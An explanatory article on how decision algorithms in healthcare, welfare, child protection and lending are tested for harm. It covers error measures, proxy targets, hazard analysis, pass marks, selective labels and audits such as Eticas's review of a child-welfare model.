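# Testing decision algorithms for harm before and after release, and why it is often skipped

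## What testing a decision algorithm means

A decision algorithm is a rule, statistical model or AI model whose output people use to decide how to treat someone. Hospitals use such algorithms to find patients who need treatment, welfare agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate, employers to shortlist applicants, and police forces to identify possible suspects. Testing one for harm means finding out how often it goes wrong, for which people, and what then happens to them. Some of this can be done before release, but the rest has to wait until staff use the algorithm on real cases.

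### From data to action

Getting from a person's data to a decision about that person usually takes four steps. Someone enters data, such as a patient's age and test results. The algorithm turns the data into a score, often an estimated probability. It then flags everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Finally, someone decides whether to act on the flag.

Changing a decision threshold can change who receives a treatment even when the model stays the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumor is malignant. Specialists often recommend advanced surgery if the probability is at least 10% and a more conservative operation if it is lower. The 10% threshold is a value judgment, because a surgeon who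 adopts it accepts up to nine women having advanced surgery for a benign tumor for every woman who has it for a malignant one. This treats the benefit to the woman with cancer as nine times the harm to each of the others. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5% (up to nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (up to three for every two cancers).

### Training data, test data and benchmarks

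Developers build a model by fitting it to training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. A model can fit the quirks of those cases, so its score on them can overstate how well it will do on new ones. Developers therefore set some cases aside and score the finished model on this held-out test set. A benchmark is a fixed, shared test set on which many teams score and compare their models. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that the method relies on the test set behaving like a fresh sample, and that reusing the test set undermines this guarantee. Each time a team keeps a model because it did well on the test set, the test set becomes a little more like training data.

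"Validation" means different things in EU law and medical statistics. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "validation data" as data used to tune a model during development, and "testing data" as data used for the independent check before sale. Medical statisticians call the check itself "validation". It is internal when the cases come from the same population as the training data, and external when they come from another place, period or setting. For example, ADNEX's developers used 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and its external validation used 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

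### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix sets what the algorithm predicted against what turned out to be true. This is the one that Van Calster and colleagues report for those 894 women at the 10% threshold:

| | Malignant tumor | Benign tumor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
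| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

All the basic measures come from dividing one of these numbers by another:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of everyone who has the outcome | 434 / 894 = 49% |
| Detection rate (sensitivity) | of the people who have the outcome, the share the algorithm flags | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | of the people who do not have it, the share the algorithm leaves unflagged | 296 / 460 = 64% |
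| False positive rate | of the people who do not have it, the share wrongly flagged | 164 / 460 = 36% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | of the people flagged, the share who have the outcome | 414 / 578 = 72% |
| Accuracy | share of everyone the algorithm classifies correctly | 710 / 894 = 79% |

People often confuse the detection rate, which is the share of women with cancer who are flagged, with the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged women who have cancer. The PPV fits the surgeon's decision, which has to be based on the flag because nobody yet knows which women have cancer.

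The PPV also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a clinic used ADNEX on 1,000 women, of whom only 50 had a malignant tumor, and the detection rate and specificity stayed the same (in a new population they might not). The algorithm would catch about 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 339 of the other 950. The PPV would drop from 72% to 12%, so about seven out of eight flags would be false alarms.

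Two other measures use the scores themselves and need no threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Of the people with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

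ADNEX had a calibration problem. The validation study found 23% more malignant tumors than the model's probabilities implied. A common cause of such a gap is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to, but the counts alone are not enough to establish that cause here.

None of these numbers settles whether surgeons should use the model. For that, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure such as net benefit, which builds in the value judgment behind the threshold. It is the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives, and at a 10% threshold the weight is one ninth:

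414/894 − (1/9 × 164/894) = 0.44

Giving every woman advanced surgery, without using a model, scores 0.43 on the same data. The model's gain over this is equivalent to about 14 more correctly treated cancers per 1,000 women, which is worthwhile but much less impressive than an AUROC of 0.91 sounds.

### Where accuracy misleads

Most people judge an algorithm by its accuracy, which can hide serious harm. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease. An algorithm that flags no one is right about the 950 healthy people and wrong about the 50 sick ones, so it is 95% accurate with a detection rate of zero. Another algorithm that finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 90 healthy people is 90% accurate. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the first algorithm, even though it never finds a case. The rarer the outcome, the more easily an algorithm that never predicts it can beat a useful one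 on accuracy.

Averages can also hide poor performance for a small group. Suppose an algorithm is right for 96% of a group of 900 people and 66% of a group of 100. It classifies 930 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its overall accuracy is 93%, but its error rate is 34% in the smaller group and 4% in the larger one. If it did no better than a coin toss for the smaller group, overall accuracy would still be 91.4%. Only subgroup evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group, would reveal this difference.

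Another defect of accuracy is that it gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equal weight, whereas the 10% threshold is based on the view that a missed cancer is much worse. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's underestimated risks in the ADNEX data, its detection rate rose but its accuracy fell. The journal version of the guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), omits accuracy from its list of what developers should always report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome.

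### Testing a model and testing a system

Even with better measures, the test data limits what developers can find. A held-out test set lets them measure how a model performs on more data of the same kind as its training data, which is useful but misses much of what harms people.

Developers often train a model on a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is. The test set contains the same proxy, so a model that predicts cost well and illness poorly still gets an excellent score. Fraud detection has the problem of selective labels. An agency knows the truth only about the claims it chose to investigate, so the rest are missing from both the training data and the test data. A test score is also a poor guide to how a model will perform at another hospital whose patients differ from those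 in the test set.

Staff also respond to the algorithm's output. For example, a model might predict which patients will do badly after a certain treatment. If doctors withhold the treatment from those patients, some who would have been saved by it may die, and the model's predictions will look correct in the hospital's records. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They showed that a model can keep good discrimination (the ranking ability that AUROC measures) or good calibration after release and still make patients worse off. A check on live data can therefore miss the harm if it measures only whether predictions came true.

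Test results can also go out of date. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats them as time-bound because an AI system's surroundings change and some systems keep learning.

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argued that the standard held-out test evaluates training data and learning methods but does not estimate the benefits and harms of a system in use. They noted that a model with 99% accuracy may fail severely in the remaining 1% of cases. In the 1980s, researchers proposed testing language systems both on a random sample and on sets of sentences that express the same meaning in different words. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the later narrowing of testing to the success of statistical methods in the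 1990s.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, and found 195 that evaluated a model. Of these, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 53 used any other kind (some used both), and none analyzed fairness. This design is sensible for comparing learning methods, but treating the resulting score as evidence that a product is fit for use requires six assumptions. The first three are that only direct consequences matter, that the setting can be reduced to some inputs and a correct answer, and that the inputs are irrelevant once the prediction is made (so a missed pedestrian on the sidewalk counts the same as one in the road). The others are that effects on different people fit on a single numerical scale, that all errors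 are equally bad, and that the test data resemble the data in use. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that even careful evaluations tend to drop one assumption and keep the others, though they do not accuse anyone of believing all six.

Mainstream evaluation is still mainly offline and pre-deployment, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), which argues that many of the most consequential behaviors emerge only after release. A deployed system includes data collection, software, several models and the people who respond to the output, while a benchmark usually covers one model. The paper calls for auditors to keep estimating, with stated uncertainty, the risk that a live system is breaking a requirement such as fairness or safety. It is a position paper and offers arguments and examples rather than measurements, but its diagnosis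 matches that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world performance.

A small pilot by NIST (2025) measured the gap, though for chatbots. Evaluators gave each application a fixed list of prompts, and separately had people use it in realistic settings. Annotators judged the conversations, and their judgments contributed to a risk score out of 10. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.06 with human users, while a meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.56 with human users. The annotators answered partly different questions in the two settings, so the size of these differences means little. But a fixed set of inputs can evidently make a system look either better or worse than it is in use.

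NIST's 2025 outline uses "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification and "validation" for checking that it suits its intended use, which requires knowing who will use it and for what. The vocabulary is not settled. NIST was still requesting comments on how to define testing and evaluation in its August draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) offers a more practical approach, replacing the question "what score did the system achieve?" with the question of what claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions. This question applies to data from live use as much as to benchmark scores.

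### The stages of testing

An organization that tests thoroughly starts by deciding which harms to look for and what result would be good enough. It assembles test cases varied enough to reveal those harms, reports the results separately for each group of people, and tries the finished model on data from other places, periods and populations. It then tests the model on live cases, perhaps first in a silent trial, where the people making decisions don't see the output, and then in a pilot, where use is limited but has real consequences. After release, the organization monitors the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives three purposes for monitoring: confirming that the system works as expected in the real world, tracking unforeseen outputs, and catching unexpected consequences of using it in new or changing settings. The organization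 can also be audited at any of these points. An audit is a structured assessment of a specific system against stated expectations, with documented findings. Earlier steps may need repeating, since monitoring may reveal a problem that calls for new test cases, and a new threshold changes who gets flagged even if the model stays the same.

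## Choosing the harms to test for and the standard to pass

Before running an algorithm to test it for harm, testers need to choose a particular harm to look for and a result that would count as failure. The four steps in making these choices are to name the decision and everyone it affects, write down what each kind of error does to those people, check that the model predicts the quantity that matters, and set the pass marks. A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later, because testers usually don't question the target or the list of harms in later tests.

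### The decision and what its errors do

A goal such as "detect fraud" is too vague to test. "Each month, pick 500 housing-benefit claims for a home visit" is better, since it specifies what gets picked, how often, and what happens next. A team can then list the people affected, starting with claimants, whether flagged or not. Their children may also lose out if payments stop, and investigators have to handle the workload. People missing from the data belong on the list too, because an algorithm can't flag someone it has no record of. This matters a lot if the flag leads to help.

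How much harm an error does depends on what the algorithm's output is used for. If a flag brings a patient extra nursing care, a false positive wastes some nursing time, while a false negative leaves a sick person without help. If the flag starts a fraud investigation, a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, point out that an agency can cut its own costs while pushing delays, paperwork and appeals onto applicants. They want auditors to count those burdens as part of the system's performance. A confusion matrix doesn't include them, so someone has to record them separately.

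### Predicting the wrong thing

The best-known example of a harmful proxy target comes from US health systems, which used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for programs that offered people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, but health systems treated its score as a measure of need.

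Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet a test of the model against its own target, cost, would have found little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. The disparity in health arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Leaving race out of the model's inputs, as the developers had done, did not prevent the disparity.

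To show the size of the problem, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, and carried on until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu present this as what a better target would achieve, but no model produced it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three models on the same data and changed only the target. These are the results for the highest-scoring 3% of patients:

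| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the algorithm's target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The patients selected under the new target also accounted for less of the spending, so someone mainly concerned with the budget could still defend the old one.

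Predicting cost made some sense, because the programs existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Doctors had some say in who joined, but corrected only a little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

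The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were still planning to add the change to a future version.

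Other teams can run the same checks before release. They can directly measure what they care about, at least for a sample of people, and see whether people with equal scores are equally in need. They can also train the model on several plausible targets and compare whom each version selects. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the goal. They warn that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after the objective is chosen.

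### A method from safety engineering

A team that lists harms from memory will mostly list what it already worries about. Safety engineers have more systematic methods, such as System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work in the early 2000s and is used in aviation and nuclear power. Its premise is that accidents can come from the way people, software and organizations interact, even when each part works as designed.

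Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI and tried it on three systems. One was a model under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid. For the sepsis model these were death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation and loss of patient privacy. The analysts also name the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss, such as a model that performs too poorly.
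2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back to them. A data team controls the dataset, for example, and a doctor decides whether to order tests. If the hospital obliges doctors to follow the alert, the analysts draw the alert as a controller too, even though its official role is only to support decisions.
3. Take each action in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. It could be missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or too short.
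4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and turn the answers into safety requirements and tests.

The examples below show how the last two steps might look for the alert itself. They are illustrative, except for the misunderstood alert, which comes from the published analysis.

| Problem | Harm | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for an infant with sepsis | Treatment starts late | Vital signs missing from the record | Delete some readings from past cases and rerun the model |
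| Alert for a healthy infant | Needless blood tests and antibiotics | Threshold too low for this ward | Count false alarms per day in a silent trial |
| Alert arrives after the doctor already suspects sepsis | No time gained | Data reach the model hours late | Compare the time of each alert with the doctor's first note of suspicion |
| Doctor misunderstands a correct alert | Wrong test or diagnosis | The alert gives no reason | Watch doctors respond to alerts in a simulation |

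A confusion matrix would reveal only the first two problems. In the other two the model may have classified the infant correctly.

This work takes time, but not a prohibitive amount. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied STPA and an older method to an image-generation product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of a single stage, and gathering the information took three workshop sessions with 15 artists and interviews with eight experts. The researchers identified social and ethical risks without detailed knowledge of the model, so organizations that buy an algorithm from a vendor may be able to do the same. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), by an overlapping team, reports from interviews with 30 industry practitioners that such methods could give their work useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.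 These studies show that the methods produce a list of harms, but they don't measure how much the list leaves out.

### Finding harms nobody listed

A study has made that kind of measurement for the older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An FMEA team goes through a process step by step, lists what could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two English hospital teams do this for two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the nine they missed involved omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the database.

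The percentage is rough because it is based on only 22 incidents, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong. Still, experienced people overlooked a failure that was happening regularly in their own hospitals, and their estimates of how often things went wrong bore little relation to the reports. The researchers asked outside staff to review the analysis. Only three replied, but one of them named further omissions, including checks for allergies.

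FMEA's scoring gives a failure with severity 3 and likelihood 8 the same priority as one with severity 8 and likelihood 3, although the second could be far worse for the patient. Shebl and colleagues consider multiplying the scores mathematically invalid, because the scales give only an order and an 8 isn't twice as much as a 4. Scorers also disagree. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that in a UK radiotherapy department, staff members' scores differed by more than five points for 17 of 34 failures. When they met to settle the scores, they dropped two failures and added four. It seems sensible to use FMEA to list failures but to be wary of its ranking.

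The omitted doses suggest that the easiest remedy is to read the incident reports before the meeting. A benefits agency could do the same with complaints and overturned decisions. A new algorithm has no incidents yet, but the process it replaces will have some, and so may similar systems elsewhere.

People affected by a decision can describe harms that never reach a database. Rismani and colleagues recommend involving affected communities when listing losses. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) make a similar case in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, drawing on their work at Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms. If a government register misses a whole population, a model built from it will miss that population too, and so will any test built from the same register. Eticas has audited systems whose owners gave it no access, using crowdsourced evidence and records of what happened to people.

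Outsiders can also look for trouble without a fixed list. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a model for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, from its published methodology and found contaminated training data and a biased database. In a lawsuit over face recognition in Buenos Aires, court-ordered experts found that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, the only people it could legally search for. A test of how well the system matched faces would not have uncovered this. Outsiders need access, however. Amnesty International couldn't get it when it tried to audit a welfare algorithm in the Indian state of Telangana, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. None of these cases produced a figure comparable to the 59%, so it is hard to say which approach finds the most.

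### Pass marks and stop rules

A pass mark needs a measure, a minimum value, and the threshold at which the algorithm will run. It should also specify the groups for which the algorithm must meet it. The organization also has to choose a measure of fairness at this point, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model. A stop rule sets out what happens if the algorithm fails and who can halt the project.

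The passing thresholds should be based on the harms already written down, as the surgeons' 10% threshold for ovarian tumors is. A benefits agency could likewise decide how many innocent people it is willing to investigate for each case of fraud it finds, and set the minimum positive predictive value (PPV) accordingly.

If a team chooses its measure after seeing the results, it can pick whichever one looks best. In *Machine learning in children's services*, Clayton, Sanders and colleagues (2021) worked with four English local authorities on models to predict whether a child's case would escalate, for example to a child protection plan. Before the analysis, they set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision, which summarizes the PPV across all possible thresholds. None of their 24 models reached it. Ten had an AUROC above 0.65, so if the team had chosen its measure afterwards, it could have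 reported that ten models passed.

The mark for average precision is much harder to reach than the one for AUROC. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so 0.65 is a modest improvement, but it gives an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, which was between 2% and 17% here. A model could fall well short of 0.65 and still be useful for something low-risk, such as offering families a voluntary service. The researchers still considered their mark lower than they would want for real use, and the models' errors support their caution. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reported that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and six out of ten flags were wrong. Clayton and colleagues worried that a missing flag might discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

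Organizations that buy a system need stop rules too. Community Care also reported that Hackney, a London council, dropped a commercial profiling system in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". A council can judge this much sooner if it has written down the benefits it expects and a date for checking them.

### A child-welfare model that predicted separation

Eticas audited a national system in Latin America that went wrong at nearly every step. The system scores children each month for the risk that someone will violate their rights, and local childhood offices in pilot municipalities receive lists of those to prioritize. It suggests an alert for children in the 95th percentile of risk. The model uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including education and criminal records, and the dataset covers 3.9 million children. Eticas did the audit for the responsible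 ministry in 2019 and 2020, after the international institution that funded the system prompted it. The auditors had broad access to the data and compared predictions across groups on the test set. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the findings only in 2026, and they cannot name the country because of confidentiality obligations.

The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection program that involves separation from the family, not whether someone will violate the child's rights. The auditors found that the developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe abuses without entering such a program, because there is no place for them, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of the case. The model therefore steers caseworkers toward children who resemble the agency's past cases.

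The headline result was an AUROC of 0.94. At the threshold for alerts, the detection rate was 73%, so the system missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the 0.94 is inflated because only about 3 in 1,000 children experience the outcome. Rarity alone doesn't raise an AUROC, which measures how often the model ranks a child who was later separated above one who wasn't, although a large number of obviously safe children does make the ranking easier. They are right that the figure doesn't measure performance at the threshold in use. Nor does it mean that the model is right about 94% of children, so it doesn't justify a caseworker setting aside an unflagged child.

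Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report a PPV, but their figures allow a rough calculation. It is not part of the audit, and it assumes that the system flags exactly the top 5% of all 3.9 million children:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 5% of 3,900,000 | 195,000 |
| Children who will be separated | 0.3% of 3,900,000 | 11,700 |
| Of these, flagged | 73% of 11,700 | about 8,540 |
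| Of these, missed | 11,700 − 8,540 | about 3,160 |
| PPV | 8,540 / 195,000 | about 4% |

The pilot covers only some municipalities, so the real counts would be smaller, but the PPV doesn't depend on the size of the population. About 1 flagged child in 23 would be separated, which is still nearly 15 times the average rate. A 4% PPV might be fine if a flag only brings a family an offer of help, but it would be a very weak basis for anything coercive. Some of the other flagged children may be suffering abuse that never leads to separation, and the target provides no way to count them.

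The developers had excluded two groups from both training and testing: children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents. Yet the system scores them every month. Neither the 0.94 nor the 73% applies to these children, so nobody knows how well the model works for them. Starting with a list of everyone the system would score might have exposed this gap.

The developers had also removed indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risk (a ratio of 1.0, against 0.78 for other children). Removing it only made the gap harder to monitor. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to be predicted high-risk, possibly because many migrant children have no national identification number and barely appear in the data. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell,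 which supported Eticas's earlier worry that the model would act as a poverty detector. These figures compare predictions rather than errors, so they can't show how much of each gap reflects a real difference in risk.

The auditors recommended telling every user what the model actually predicts and giving caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUROC. They wanted the ministry to record indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, and to measure how well the model worked for each group. They also objected to the heavy weight the model gave to some very rare signals, such as drug or alcohol abuse by the mother, which appeared in only 0.3% of the training data. They proposed handling such cases with explicit rules.

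Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the commissioning institutions never released it. The only public account is a paper by the auditors that urges funders to pay for more audits. Outsiders can't check that account without the report or the country's name. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments across the Global South in a decade.

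## Building a varied set of test cases

Testers can only find harm to the kinds of people who appear in their test cases. The developers of the Latin American child-welfare model left out 16- and 17-year-olds, so their test revealed nothing about children of that age. A coverage table helps to catch such gaps early. It sets the people the algorithm will score beside the people in the test data. This is an invented one for an algorithm that picks housing-benefit claims to investigate:

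| Group | Share of claims in use | Share of test cases | Test cases | Test cases with an overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council tenants | 45% | 62% | 1,240 | 93 |
| Private tenants | 40% | 33% | 660 | 66 |
| People in temporary housing | 9% | 5% | 100 | 4 |
| People who apply on paper | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The agency will score paper applications without having tested the algorithm on any. It has 100 test cases for people in temporary housing, but the detection rate depends only on the four that involve overpayments, so missing one more would lower the rate by 25 percentage points. The rows can also describe conditions, such as claims with blank fields or claims made on a new form. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend publishing information about test coverage along with a model's results, as software testers already do.

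Testers can fill the table from four sources: recent local records, rare cases collected on purpose, real cases with a detail changed, and invented cases.

### Recent local records

Records from the place where the algorithm will run are the best starting point, because they contain the real mix of people and real typing errors and blank fields. They can't show how well the algorithm will work elsewhere or after conditions change. They also have selective labels, meaning that the organization usually learns the outcome only for people it treated in a certain way.

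Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and grants 600. Of the 600 borrowers, 60 fail to repay, a default rate of 10%. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have repaid. If all of them would have, the default rate among all applicants would be 6% (60 out of 1,000). If none would have, it would be 46% (460 out of 1,000). The bank then tests a new model that would approve 100 of the people it refused. Switching models matters most for those 100 people, and the bank has no repayment data for any of them.

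*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on this problem from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Selection probably explains only part of this gap. The dataset contains 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, and even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58%. Either the random sample differed in some other way, perhaps in its timing, or the dataset leaves out many rejections. Still, a lender testing only on accepted applicants would have misjudged its models badly, with AUROC estimates typically off by 0.12 from the value in the random sample.

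The same thing happens wherever a decision hides an outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

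### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most convincing remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases. If the bank lent to 50 of the 400 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 20 defaulted, it could estimate that 160 of the 400 would have defaulted. Its estimate of the default rate among all applicants would then be about 22%, with a plausible range of 17% to 27%.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does something like this. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, but it also checks a small random sample almost line by line. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used nearly 72,000 of these random audits to study people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants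 who had underreported similar amounts of tax. In simulations, choosing audits by total underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits led to lower audit rates for Black claimants than for others. The targeted audits alone would have been a poor basis for either finding, because they cover only people the IRS had already picked out.

Random checks of benefit claims in Sweden had a similar use. They showed that women made no more mistakes than men, yet one of the social security agency's models was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions gives caseworkers a random mix of claims with high and low risk scores, according to the campaign group Foxglove in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. Counting the fraud among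 the low-scoring claims would show what the algorithm misses, provided the caseworkers don't know which claims scored high or low.

Random checks cost money and can burden the people checked. A lender has to make loans it expects won't be repaid, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) gives this as the reason data from such checks are scarce. A benefits agency has to investigate people it has no reason to suspect.

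In some settings, random checks would be unacceptable. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient whom they expect not to recover. The patient's death doesn't show whether they were right. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, the withdrawal of treatment or another event such as organ failure had made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

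Shen and colleagues scored models separately on the known outcomes and on their agreement with the experts. Models with similar AUROCs on the known cases could give very different probabilities for the unknown ones. Earlier researchers had often counted every unknown case as a failure to recover, which mostly trains a model to predict when doctors stop treatment. Expert estimates avoid that mistake, but they are still guesses, and the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who made the original decision.

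Testers can also try to correct the figures statistically. One common method gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. On the Monedo data, it did no better than ignoring the problem when measured by AUROC, and only slightly better on two measures closer to a lender's concerns. Reweighting can't help with kinds of people the lender never accepts, because the data includes no accepted applicants like them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) had already warned in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail for selective labels.

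Kozodoi and colleagues got much better results by giving each rejected applicant a rough probability of default, using it to draw an outcome at random, and scoring the model on accepted and rejected applicants together. Averaging over many draws cut the typical error in AUROC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method depends on those rough probabilities, although in simulations even poor ones worked better than leaving the rejected applicants out.

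When none of this is possible, testers can report bounds, such as the 6% and 46% for the bank, which are valid but often too wide to be useful. Suppose an agency investigates the 500 claims its algorithm flags, finds fraud in 100 and never looks at the other 9,500. The detection rate could be anything from 1% (if all the others are fraudulent) to 100% (if none are). *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that such data can't determine a model's average error for the whole population without further assumptions. If the agency checked 300 of those 9,500 claims at random and found three frauds, the estimated detection rate would be about 51%, but anything between roughly 27% and 84% would remain plausible.

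### Wrong outcomes and leaked answers

A recorded outcome can also be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and investigators mistakenly record fraud in 2% of the 950 honest ones. The records then contain 69 frauds, of which 19 are false. A perfect algorithm would flag only the 50 real ones, so its measured detection rate would be 72%. An algorithm that repeated the investigators' mistakes would score higher, even if those mistakes fell mostly on one group of claimants.

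A benefits agency can reduce errors in the recorded decisions it tests against by waiting for appeals to finish before it uses a case. It can also ask two people to re-examine a sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's output. The sample should include cases where the algorithm agrees with the recorded decision, since both may be wrong. If reviewers look only at disagreements, their corrections can raise the algorithm's score but not lower it.

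Leakage is the opposite danger, because it makes an algorithm look too good. The model gets information during development that it wouldn't have in use, often from the test cases themselves. If a patient has been in hospital three times and the developers split those stays between training and test data, the model may recognize the patient instead of the illness. Keeping all of one person's records in the same set prevents this. Developers may also include an input that staff record only after the outcome. For example, a model meant to give early warning of sepsis will do very well in testing if its inputs include the order for antibiotics.

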